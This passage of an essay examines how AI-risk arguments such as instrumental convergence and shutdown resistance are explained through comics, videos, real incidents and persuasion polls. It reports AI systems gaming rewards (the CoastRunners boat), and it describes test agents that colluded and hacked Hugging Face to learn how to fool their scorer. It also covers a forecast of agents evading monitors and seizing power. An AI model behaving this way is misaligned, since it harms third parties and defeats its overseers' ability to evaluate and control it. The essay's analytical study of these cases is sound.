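*Demystifying “Alignment” through a Comic* uses blobs as characters, including an AI that wants sugar. One reader found the blobs cute and sometimes good at explaining the ideas, but suspected the writing made too many unclear leaps. Another warned that newcomers wouldn't know "save scumming", a video-game term for reloading a saved game until things go well, and suggested "trial and error" instead. Both complaints are about the wording, which is relatively easy to fix.

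The second reader also objected to a scene in which a blob bites off someone's finger to stop them from pressing a button. The reader thought people would ask how software could bite a finger, which would distract from the main point. The reader advised explaining why the AI would want to prevent the press without specifying how, and the author changed the scene.

A writer can say that the system would find some way to stop someone from pressing the button, but an artist who shows the act has to choose a way, and readers can then object to that choice. One solution is to show only the result. For example, someone presses the button, nothing happens, and the next panel shows a cable that the AI disconnected a week earlier. "The Button" had a related problem because it showed the robot's reaction to the button but not what pressing it would have done.

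A third reader planned to assign the blob comic in a course on psychology and AI, and expected students to ask why such a clever blob still wanted sugar instead of deciding to want money or power. The question is natural because the blob looks enough like a person to invite comparison, and an obsession with sugar would look childish in a person. An extra panel could explain that the blob would judge any new goal by how much sugar it would bring, so it might well seek power, but as a means of getting sugar. This explanation assumes that training gave the blob sugar as a final goal, which Turner's argument about reward gives reason to doubt.

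The cartoonist Scott McCloud argues that simplified faces are popular partly because many different readers can identify with them, a theory Farinella calls untested. If McCloud is right, giving a robot a simple face would help readers see its choice from the robot's position, but they might also attribute the choice to fear or resentment, as some listeners do with the coffee line. Farinella warns that human-like characters may give readers a false sense of understanding.

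The blob comic reflects an earlier view of its author, who has since rejected several foundational assumptions of mainstream alignment research but keeps the comic online as a record. The author explains this in a note above the comic, but people can easily leave the note out when they copy the pictures elsewhere.

### Drawings and flashcards

Nicky Case's *AI Safety for Fleshy Humans* is a long written guide that includes comics. Case published its three parts between May 2024 and December 2025 with Hack Club, a worldwide community of teenage programmers. In one comic, a man tells a robot catboy maid to keep the house clean. The robot works out that humans cause the mess and throws him out.

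On its own, the comic makes the same point as the King Midas story. The text around it also covers instrumental convergence. The comic could introduce that idea too if Ham reached for the off switch and the robot considered how dirty the house would get once it was switched off.

The text also says that AI risk has nothing to do with machines becoming conscious, just as a nuclear bomb can be unsafe without being conscious. But someone who looks only at the drawings will see a character who wears a costume, has a job and reasons in words. This is probably a small problem, because few people will take a catboy maid as a prediction. A realistic metal robot might mislead more readers, since some would assume the artist meant it as one.

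Case includes optional flashcards in the guide and recommends reviewing each one at growing intervals, for example after one day, then two, then four. Much of the guide argues that AI safety matters, and one LessWrong reader who liked it thought the cards would distract people who were reading to decide whether that is true. The reader thought flashcards suit texts whose readers want to memorise concepts.

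The objection holds when the goal is to judge an argument. A flashcard can usefully ask what an instrumental goal is. But if it asks whether people could switch off a very capable AI, the answer on the back is the author's opinion, and someone who reviews the card for months is rehearsing that opinion. Still, Case worries that people forget what they read within two weeks, and nobody can judge an argument they have forgotten. Cards could help people judge the argument if they also covered its exceptions, such as when a robot would have no reason to protect its switch.

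Khan leaves more room for doubt in *Meet AI*, a comic published in the online magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Khan asks whether the existential threat is real and why media coverage of AI differs so much from the state of the research.

### Talking to the camera, and animation

For *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Austin and Abramovitch asked people whom they thought of as AI safety communicators, and nearly everyone named Robert Miles first. Miles appears on screen in his own videos. In a 2017 video for the YouTube channel Computerphile, he describes a robot that is on its way to make tea and is about to step on a baby. He then varies how much the robot values having its stop button pressed and works out what it would do in each case. In this format, the speaker can state every condition aloud, and viewers see a real person.

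Rational Animations uses animated stories instead. According to the tracking site vidIQ, the channel had 351,000 subscribers and 46 videos on 21 April 2025, and described itself as a team of about 40 people. The videos are expensive to make. Good Ventures' *Rational Animations* (2024) lists a two-year grant of $1,495,355 for the cost of animations on AI risk and other topics. The channel told Austin and Abramovitch that its grants and spending came to $4,395,132. That is about $95,500 for each of the 46 videos, although the two figures may not cover the same period.

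Animation is so expensive that a team can't easily redo a scene that confuses people, whereas a writer can replace a misunderstood sentence in a few minutes. Animators would do better to show test viewers rough sketches with a spoken script, and ask them to explain the argument back, before animating it.

View counts don't measure whether viewers understood. Austin and Abramovitch estimated that people had watched about 31.6 million minutes of Miles's videos. They multiplied views by length and assumed that the average viewer watched a third of each video. The creator of another channel on their list disputed several of their figures and said that viewers watched only about 12% of his most popular podcasts.

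Austin and Abramovitch then multiplied the minutes by scores for the audience, the message and how well the video conveys it. Instrumental convergence is one example they give of an idea a video might convey well or badly. They judge how well a video conveys its message by comparing it with an average one by Miles. Suppose one channel has 10 million minutes and a score of 1 for conveying its message, and another has 20 million minutes and a score of 0.5. If their audience and message scores are equal, the two channels get the same total, even if hardly any viewers of either could say why an AI would resist shutdown.

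### Do people learn more from comics?

Researchers have compared comics with text on other scientific subjects. Farinella's review covers four such studies in most detail:

| Subject | Participants | Use of the comic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary biology | 98 students not majoring in the subject | Replaced a textbook | Similar knowledge, more engagement |
| Viruses | 873 high-school students | Compared with an essay | Similar knowledge, more engagement |
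| Business | 114 students | Added to a course | Similar knowledge, more engagement |
| Nanotechnology | 194 adults in Taiwan | 109-page comic compared with a 10-page booklet | No significant difference in understanding or attitude |

In the nanotechnology study, 83% of comic readers wanted to learn more through the same medium, compared with 71% of text readers. If the two groups were about the same size, that 12-point gap has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the advantage could be very small. The comic was also nearly 11 times as long as the text booklet, and the two didn't contain identical information.

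None of these studies tested a comic about AI risk. Learning facts about viruses also differs from following an argument that depends on conditions, because pictures show conditions badly.

Comics have done better in medicine, where several studies found that they improved understanding or recall compared with text. In one study, animated videos explained medical practices better than comics did, and both did better than text alone. Farinella cautions that medical comics often tell personal stories, which are easier to draw and to identify with than abstract subjects. Readers can imagine missing a dose of medicine themselves, but the reasons a hypothetical machine would stop people from switching it off are much further from their experience.

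What the comics themselves contributed is also unclear, because many of them told a story while the text they replaced did not. The evolution study raises the possibility that a prose story might have worked as well. For AI risk, an experiment could give one group a story as a comic, a second group the same story in prose, and a third a plain explanation, then ask all three the questions about the greenhouse controller. If the two story groups did equally well, and better than the third, the benefit would come from the story rather than the pictures.

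The experiment would need to measure belief separately from understanding. Farinella cites research in which people absorbed claims from stories as facts, even when the stories were labelled as fiction, and the effect on their beliefs grew over time. A comic might therefore convince many people that AI will resist shutdown without teaching them why it would.

### Interesting but irrelevant

Educational psychologists use the term "seductive details" for material that is interesting but irrelevant to what a lesson explains. In four experiments published in 1998, Shannon Harp and Richard Mayer gave students a passage about how lightning forms. Some versions included entertaining asides and pictures, such as stories about people struck by lightning. Students who read those versions recalled fewer of the main points and did worse at applying the explanation to new problems. The asides did more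 harm at the beginning of the passage than at the end. Harp and Mayer concluded that the asides led readers to organise what followed around the wrong ideas.

An amusing drawing can be part of the explanation rather than a seductive detail. The blob's sugar, for example, gives the story the final goal it needs. The robot maid's costume could be removed without affecting the reasoning, though it may still be harmless. An attack scene that shows how frightening a robot looks is more worrying, because it can lead readers to interpret everything after it as a story about violence. Harp and Mayer's result suggests putting such a scene after the explanation, though comics often open with their most striking picture to attract readers.

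A comic can also teach more people than an article by attracting more readers, even if a smaller share of them understand it. Suppose 1,000 people see a link. If 100 of them read an article and half of those understand the argument, 50 people have learned it. If 200 read a comic and 40% of those understand, 80 people have. Students in the experiments had to read what their teachers gave them, so the results may underestimate how much comics help people who would otherwise read nothing. Some of the studies in Farinella's review also found that students with no prior knowledge benefited most. Someone would have to measure whether AI risk comics attract enough additional readers to make up for any loss in understanding.

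### Glowing brains and Terminators

Many people see a stock picture of AI before they read any explanation of it. Better Images of AI, a project that offers free alternatives by human artists, objects to pictures of glowing brains, cyborgs and the robot from the *Terminator* films. According to AIhub's *Review of “Exploring metaphors of AI”* (2025), the project argues that such pictures mislead people about what AI can do, hide its makers' responsibility, and leave the public confused or frightened.

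Writers who worry about existential risk have their own reasons to avoid these pictures. A Terminator has a metal body and seems to hate people, but the argument about shutdown requires neither a body nor hatred. A glowing brain suggests a human mind inside the machine. The project's point about responsibility also applies, since a picture of a robot alone on a battlefield doesn't show that a company chose to build it.

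The evidence that pictures have these effects is less clear than the case against using them. The review describes a workshop at which the project presented its argument alongside Cheng and colleagues' survey of American metaphors for AI. But that survey and Hou and colleagues' experiment are both about words, and pictures could have a stronger effect. Researchers could test this directly by showing readers the same article with either a picture of a Terminator, a photograph of a data centre or no picture, then asking them what the article claimed.

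The alternative images also imply views about what AI is. One of the project's images, "Stochastic Parrots at Work", shows neon birds in an office with three people, servers and filing cabinets. "Stochastic parrot" is a critics' name for a language model, and implies that it repeats patterns without understanding them. The people and servers correct the impression that AI exists by itself, but the birds reflect one side of a debate about what it is. The image would be a poor illustration for an article about systems that plan, just as a Terminator would be for one about chatbots that make things up.

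## Do real cases explain the argument better than invented stories?

A listener can dismiss the coffee robot or the paperclip maximiser by saying that nobody would build such a machine. That objection doesn't work against something a real system has done. But anyone who uses a real case has to find out why the system acted as it did, whereas Russell could stipulate why his robot disables its switch. The actual reason may have little to do with the argument.

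Many of the real cases speakers use are examples of specification gaming, or reward hacking, where a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not want. The best-known example involves a boat.

### A boat that never finished its race

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Human players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race.

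The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each target is worth 10 points. A boat that races properly hits 20 targets in 100 seconds and scores 200 points. A boat that circles the lagoon every 12 seconds completes eight circles in those 100 seconds, hits 24 targets and scores 240 points. Racing would score more only if finishing earned a bonus of more than 40 points.

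DeepMind (2020) used the boat to illustrate a problem with reward shaping, or rewarding an agent for steps on the way to a goal. Some shaping rewards avoid the problem. For example, if the boat gained a point for every metre it moved towards the finish and lost a point for every metre it moved away, a full circle would earn nothing.

The case shows that a system can earn a high score without doing what the people who chose the score intended, even when those people are experts. The King Midas story makes the same point, but this case is real. However, the boat didn't gather resources, because the targets were worth points and had no other use. It also couldn't affect whether the researchers stopped it, and nothing suggests that it had any internal representation of them. A listener can reasonably conclude that the researchers should fix the score and try again.

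The game could have illustrated instrumental convergence if the boats had needed fuel. A boat trained to finish the race and a boat trained to hit targets would both have stopped to refuel.

Broadview Press's *Case Study* (2025), a teaching exercise about the boat, asks students what lessons the boat example offers for self-driving vehicles, robotics and resource management. The lesson about misleading scores applies to all three. Students would need a different example to learn why a system might resist correction.

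### The student's pitch

A computing student's short pitch on the Effective Altruism Forum begins with an example of reward hacking, in which someone gives a Roomba robot vacuum the task of not bumping into walls and it learns to drive backwards because it has no sensors on its back. The student then imagines a robot that steps on a baby on its way to get coffee, followed by a very intelligent AI whose job is to make paperclips. This AI would realise that people don't want their electronic devices turned into paperclips, but "it will do what you programmed it with". If it also realised that people would try to stop it, it might try to get rid of them.

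One commenter, who had read some argumentation theory, thought the pitch worked because it explains how the evidence supports the claim. Theorists call this link the warrant, and the commenter thought most people omit or muddle it. The warrant here is that an AI can understand what people want without pursuing it, which answers the objection that a clever enough AI would work out what its makers really meant.

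The commenter is right about that distinction, although "programmed" is misleading because nobody writes a modern AI system's goals into it as code. The pitch also has to justify the step from pursuing the wrong thing to removing people who interfere. The student does this in one sentence, using the paperclip AI. So the real case supports the claim that goals can go wrong, but the pitch still relies on an invented one to explain why the system would resist.

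The student could not remember the pitch ever failing to convince someone. At a university club, an alumnus asserted the danger without explaining it, and a new member said the pitch was convincing. In a class discussion, a classmate with a counterargument was told that the concern didn't apply to a tool such as ChatGPT, which could only produce text for people to act on. The classmate answered "hmm", which the student counted as reluctant agreement. These are one speaker's recollections of people being persuaded, and none of those people explains the argument back. Speakers can also no longer rely on the reassurance about ChatGPT, because developers now let language models take actions themselves.

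### What the Hugging Face agents were after

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which an agent has to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve hidden data. Its developers estimate that roughly 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way, so many agents had an impossible task.

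*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined why the agents did it. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

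The investigators concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, so they didn't need to steal the answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. The investigators had AI systems classify the reasoning that 100 agents wrote down around the time they joined, allowing more than one reason per agent.

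| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Seeing what might turn up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Information about the scorer was an instrumental goal. An agent was trying to pass its task. That seemed to require making a cheat look legitimate, so the agent needed to know what the scorer checked. The agents were wrong about the scorer, because OpenAI had not set it up to check how they got the flag. An agent that knew this could have submitted the flag and would have had little reason to attack anyone, just as the coffee robot has no reason to guard its switch after the delivery.

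The incident is weaker evidence of instrumental convergence. The agents had different programs to attack and nearly all wanted the same information, which fits the idea. But they were all trying to pass the same test, and about 95% of them were copies of one model. Candidates with different questions in the same exam would all like to see the marking scheme, which tells us little about what people with other goals would want. The 66 agents that were interested in infrastructure or credentials are better evidence, because those would be useful for many other purposes.

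The case also doesn't illustrate resistance to shutdown. Some agents agreed to experiments that were likely to end their own runs, so that others could learn about the scorer. One agent that thought it was already disqualified reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This is consistent with the argument about shutdown, since an agent with almost no chance of success loses little by stopping, but the argument doesn't explain why the agent would help the others. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may be part of the reason.

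The incident bears most directly on Thorstad's point about robbing a bank, that an agent with other values won't do everything that would help with one goal. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One declined to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner for access because it considered this social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system. But Wijk and colleagues found that such concerns rarely limited what the agents did, so the agents' other values, if they had any, were a poor safeguard under the conditions of the test.

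### "Rogue" and "escaped"

People who heard about the attack from the news or a pollster usually got a much shorter account. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* described how OpenAI's agents "escaped a controlled test" and hacked into another company's systems. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll release, opens with "recent warnings about rogue AI agents".

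"Escaped" and "rogue" are both partly accurate, because the agents did go beyond the test and many of them recognised that they were doing something unauthorised. But "escaped" suggests that they wanted to be free, and "rogue" suggests that they had turned against their makers and taken up aims of their own. In fact, they went outside the test in order to pass it, which was the task they had been set. Someone who pictures a rebellion may miss this and decide that an obedient AI would be safe.

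*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) gives Cotra's own view and also uses "rogue", for a group of agents that secretly keeps itself running inside an AI company. One commenter doubted that "rogue agency" was the best description of the incident, and suggested that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator had become useful for that. This is close to a definition of instrumental goals, and a news report could include the idea in one sentence: "OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, mostly to find out how their test would be marked."

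### From one incident to extinction

Critics can object that speakers choose such cases because they are striking. Speakers have little reason to show a boat that learned to finish its race, and OpenAI acknowledges in its own post that imperfect scores often work well. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm and near-harm from AI, lists the boat case as "post-deployment", although it was a research experiment in a video game. Counting such entries would be a poor way to measure how dangerous AI systems are.

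A speaker who gives only one percentage for the Hugging Face case will mislead people, because the share of agents that joined the attack depends on which agents are counted. OpenAI launched tens of thousands. If there were 20,000, the 700 that joined were 3.5% of them. But most of the others may never have come across the messages, so we can infer little about what they would have done if they had. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined.

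Another objection is that the conditions were unusual. OpenAI had set the agents a hacking test, many of the tasks were impossible, some agents could run for days, and the company had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests. The main model was a research system that OpenAI didn't intend to release. These conditions limit what the case can show about ordinary chatbots. But the objection is weaker here than for the boat, because Hugging Face is a real company and its systems weren't part of the test.

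The investigation had limits too. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, to read about 1,300 very long records. They did not have time to check the reasons in the table carefully. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and one reader of the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, criticised the company for demanding restrictive terms while taking credit for an independent inquiry. Wijk and colleagues also did not cover two questions that, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation should address: whether agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour.

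Even a complete account of the incident would not establish that AI could cause extinction. Cotra wrote that, compared with the reward hacking known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to an AI takeover. In the rest of her argument, agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, bring in more capable models, and weaken the systems that monitor them. The company hands over more of its work to these agents, and eventually governments and armed forces depend on them enough for the agents to seize power. One commenter asked what the mechanism would be and doubted that most of the possibilities, which included a robot coup and a biological weapon, would be available within six months. Another replied that Cotra expected only the first step that soon.

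Her sequence is a forecast with at least five steps. If each step had a 70% chance given the ones before it, the whole sequence would have about a 17% chance. The incident is a good reason to raise one's estimate for the early steps, because agents did cooperate on a large scale and research ways to alter their own records. It is much weaker evidence about whether governments would come to depend on such systems.

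### Did the incident change public opinion?

Several polls asked Americans about AI and human survival in the months around the attack. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported one from shortly before the attack. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) described a September survey for Politico, and Quinnipiac released its results at the end of that month. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* gives an earlier YouGov figure.

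| Poll | Dates | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 27 November to 3 December 2024 | Concern that AI will cause the end of the human race | 36% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% of registered voters said likely |
| Politico | 13 to 15 September 2026 | Risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% said moderate, significant or almost certain |
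| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September 2026 | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The questions in the table differ too much to show that fear surged after July. A person can think extinction unlikely and still be very concerned about it, because it would be so bad. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) presented the Politico result as a measure of fear, although 26 of those 63 percentage points came from people who chose "moderate" risk.

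Answers to the same question also change without any such incident. In an early YouGov poll of 20,810 adults, 46% were very or somewhat concerned, ten points more than in late 2024. Concern then rose again after March 2025, more than a year before the attack.

Polls that repeated questions in 2026 don't isolate an effect either. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares a survey from February and March with one that ended on 19 July, only six days after the attack. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that The Straits Times reported, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. Both readings came after the incident, and the September poll had 1,277 respondents, so the three-point difference could be chance. Quinnipiac University found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day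 lives, little changed from March.

By September, people had also heard about an Anthropic researcher who resigned over the danger of extinction, and about AI companies' calls to slow development. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed news of those calls. Even a clear rise in concern would therefore have had several possible causes.

None of these polls asked people why an AI system might act against its makers' wishes. Quinnipiac came closest by asking whether respondents worried more about people using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Of these, 52% said people using AI and 33% said autonomous agents.

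## Do people who are shown the argument understand it or change their minds?

Several researchers have given people a case for taking AI risk seriously, in the form of a paragraph, a news video or an hour-long public event, and then asked about their views. Most asked how concerned people were or what their p(doom) was, meaning the probability they put on AI causing an existential catastrophe. These questions measure persuasion. Only one group looked at whether people could explain the argument, and its participants were forecasters and AI experts.

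### Short arguments and small shifts

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (AI Impacts, 2024) reports polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Each person gave a p(doom), read one short argument, answered questions about it and gave a p(doom) again. One of the eleven arguments was a control about music.

In the main round, 20% of people raised their p(doom), 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If 100 people moved up and 75 moved down, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the arguments persuaded people on balance. People who answered by choosing from buttons showing ranges gave substantially lower probabilities, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

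The first round had the opposite result. AI Impacts had listed counterarguments under each argument, and of the 40 people who saw them, 21 lowered their p(doom), 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. A split this uneven would be rare if people were equally likely to raise or lower theirs, but the group was small and the comparison is between different rounds.

People who became less worried may still have understood the argument. One of the arguments, which resembles the gorilla story, is that AI will dominate humans as humans dominate other species. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists the reply that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but haven't clearly dominated them. Someone could follow both the argument and the reply and reasonably end up less worried. A commenter on the results suggested adding an answer to each counterargument, to test whether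 the mere presence of an objection caused the fall.

The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising p(doom). According to one commenter, it gave 5% as an example of an expert estimate of the probability of extinction, which may have pulled people towards that figure. The median p(doom) in the polls was 11%, and someone who drops from 11% to 8% after learning that experts say 5% has still understood the argument.

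People's ratings of the arguments are even harder to interpret. The control argument was only that AI might contribute substantially to music production, although the poll introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. People rated it the third most compelling argument, even though it ranked third from the bottom at raising p(doom). They may have been agreeing only that AI will produce a lot of music. Another participant's rating is also hard to interpret, because they rated an argument 4 out of 5 for how compelling it was and then lowered their p(doom) from 26% to 0%.

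The arguments that raised p(doom) most were about human affairs getting out of hand: AI helps some people bring about a future that others would consider catastrophic, speeds up the development of dangerous technologies, or makes events move too fast for people to control. Arguments about AI systems as powerful new agents ranked lower. But with eleven arguments and 500 people, only about 45 people read each argument. If a fifth of them raised their p(doom), that would be nine people per argument, so two or three different answers could change the ranking.

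The poll also asked, "Do you understand this argument?" AI Impacts released its data, but its write-up did not report the answers. Even if everyone had said yes, that would be poor evidence of understanding. In experiments published in 2002 by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, people rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then lowered their ratings after trying to write down how the devices worked.

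### News items and a public talk

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for more public awareness of such risks, tested longer material in *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*. The 500 American and Dutch participants, split evenly across ten surveys, each read a news article or watched a video. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

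The researchers also asked people to list three events that could cause extinction, and counted someone as more aware if they added AI to the list or moved it higher. On this measure, awareness increased for an average of 40% of people, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the item. The measure can only show gains, because the researchers counted a lower ranking or percentage as no effect. Scored the same way, the main AI Impacts poll would show greater awareness in 20% of people, and the 15% who moved down would count as unaffected.

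The Existential Risk Observatory's study also had no control group. Someone who lists AI as a threat right after watching a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's warning may only be remembering its topic. Videos raised estimates more than articles did, but the videos included Hawking and Elon Musk, so famous speakers could explain the difference. The Observatory did not check how long any of the effects lasted.

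*AI X-risk in the News*, the Existential Risk Observatory's April 2023 follow-up with 350 Americans, found that average estimates rose by about 4 to 11 points, depending on the news item. Before seeing any item, 12.3% of participants named AI as a possible cause of extinction, up from 6.9% in December 2022. That is an increase of 78%, not the 178% given in the write-up. The test material can't explain this increase, and the Existential Risk Observatory points to the coverage that followed the release of ChatGPT.

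Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people before and after a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. Of roughly 180 attendees, 89 completed both surveys.

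The participants' average p(doom) rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of these participants, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same. The table leaves out one person who said they had heard nothing about the subject before.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Stayed the same | Moved down | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
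| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The pattern is striking, but the groups at either end are small. The 60% is nine people, and two experts moved down. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, so people who found the talk surprising might have decided that they hadn't known much beforehand. That would produce some of the same pattern.

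The answers were also coarse, because people chose from seven ranges and the researchers calculated averages from the midpoints. A change from 59% to 61% would therefore count as a rise of 20 points. Respondents also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so a person could answer 70% and still expect governments to prevent the catastrophe.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and their average answer before the talk was already about twice the 24% in the AI Impacts polls. Soares had an interest in the result because he gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience may have felt some pressure to give higher answers after the talk, although the survey was anonymous.

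Counterarguments did not have the effect here that they seemed to have in the first AI Impacts round, possibly because Soares was there to answer them, as the commenter on the polls had proposed. This is only a guess, because the two audiences differed in many other ways.

Newcomers to the subject also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The link between higher confidence and changed estimates may be a sign of greater clarity, as Kestin and Soares believe, but confidence also rises when a fluent speaker makes a difficult subject sound simple. Nobody asked the newcomers why an AI system would resist shutdown, so we can't tell from the survey whether they understood the argument better or only felt that they did.

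### Does explaining instrumental convergence persuade people?

None of the arguments in the AI Impacts polls fully explains instrumental convergence. The closest is that people will build very capable agents whose goals conflict with human welfare, and that these agents will "gain the power to achieve their goals". This includes the idea that power is useful, but it doesn't explain why agents with different goals would seek the same things, or why any of them would avoid shutdown. One commenter named instrumental convergence as a reason for concern missing from the list. The poor results for arguments about AI agents are therefore not evidence that explaining instrumental convergence fails.

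In *Effective AI Outreach*, Noah Wilson describes testing four short texts on 100 Americans. Each text was read by 25 people, who were asked whether it had changed their concern about catastrophic risks from AI and their support for regulation. The scores run from −1 (less) through 0 (no change) to 3 (much more).

| Text | Average time spent | Change in concern | Change in support for regulation |
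|---|---|---|---|
| Experts are worried | 1 min 37 s | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| Literal goals and instrumental convergence | 3 min 5 s | 1.24 | 1.60 |
| An eight-year-old hires a manager | 3 min 11 s | 1.36 | 1.60 |
| Story about gradual loss of control | 4 min 11 s | 1.88 | 2.04 |

The text on instrumental convergence uses the example of an AI assigned to design a nuclear power plant. The AI would benefit from more computing power and would try to prevent a shutdown, "not because it wants to live, but to succeed at its assigned goal". This states the argument well and rules out the literal reading that the AI is afraid to die.

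Wilson's text raised concern the least of the four, but the differences between the texts were not statistically significant. If all four worked equally well, differences in concern at least this large would occur about 18% of the time. Much of Wilson's text is also about other things. It first covers thermostats, a Tetris program that paused the game just before losing, OpenAI's racing boat and a chatbot that threatened a philosophy professor. Readers who weren't concerned may have been reacting to any of these.

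Wilson's analogy, adapted from one by Ajeya Cotra, is about a child who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can't tell an honest candidate from one who flatters or schemes, because the clever ones can pass any test a child could set. The analogy explains why developers might fail to notice misalignment, but not why systems with different goals would behave alike.

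In the story, companies punish AI systems for stealing, and the systems, which steal to achieve their assigned goals, learn to do it only when they can avoid detection. The text that did best therefore includes some instrumental reasoning, but not the claim that the same reasoning applies to most goals. It also took the longest to read, which is another possible reason for its higher score.

Overall, 79% of Wilson's participants said they were more concerned after reading, compared with the 20% who raised their p(doom) in the main AI Impacts round. Much of that difference may come from the questions. AI Impacts asked for a probability twice, while Wilson asked only once, after people had read the text, whether it had made them more concerned. He offered three answers for an increase and only one for a decrease. Twenty of his participants were friends and family, who could probably guess what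 he hoped to find.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four texts: an excerpt from Stuart Russell's essay "Of Myths and Moonshine", an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy about several technologies, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. None of the texts changed the experts' views by a statistically significant amount.

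Russell's essay states instrumental convergence in one sentence. Field describes the excerpt more generally, as a summary of fears about alignment. Experts rated the excerpt the most plausible of the four texts, but it didn't clearly change their minds. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the survey could have missed a small or moderate effect.

Readers who are less concerned after an explanation may still have understood it. A reader who follows the power plant example may also see when the AI would have no reason to resist, and end up less worried than someone who skimmed the text and remembered the threatening chatbot.

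### Are sceptics just unfamiliar with the argument?

After many conversations about AI risk, Wilson came to believe that people are sceptical because they don't know what the risks are, rather than because they have considered them and disagree. Field suggests that some experts may be sceptical for the same reason. When someone told Wilson that a machine has no desires and so no reason to misbehave, he found that explaining instrumental goals was effective.

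His survey covered 111 people, most of them academic researchers. According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the results section 21% is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves 16% who knew a little. At least 37% had therefore heard of it, and the true share is higher if any of the 63% had.

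Field found that people who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", though the correlation was modest (−0.30). Learning the argument may change people's minds, but people who are already worried about AI may also have more reason to read about it. Ten participants were AI safety researchers, who tended to know the safety concepts. If all ten were among the roughly 23 people who knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well, they made up nearly half of that group.

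Knowing the term "instrumental convergence" is different from understanding the argument. Omohundro's nephew understood the argument at nine, probably without having heard the term. About half of the experts in the survey agreed that "self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge" in sufficiently advanced AI systems, though most didn't know the term well. But someone who imagines a survival instinct could also agree with that wording, so agreement doesn't show how many had worked out the argument for themselves.

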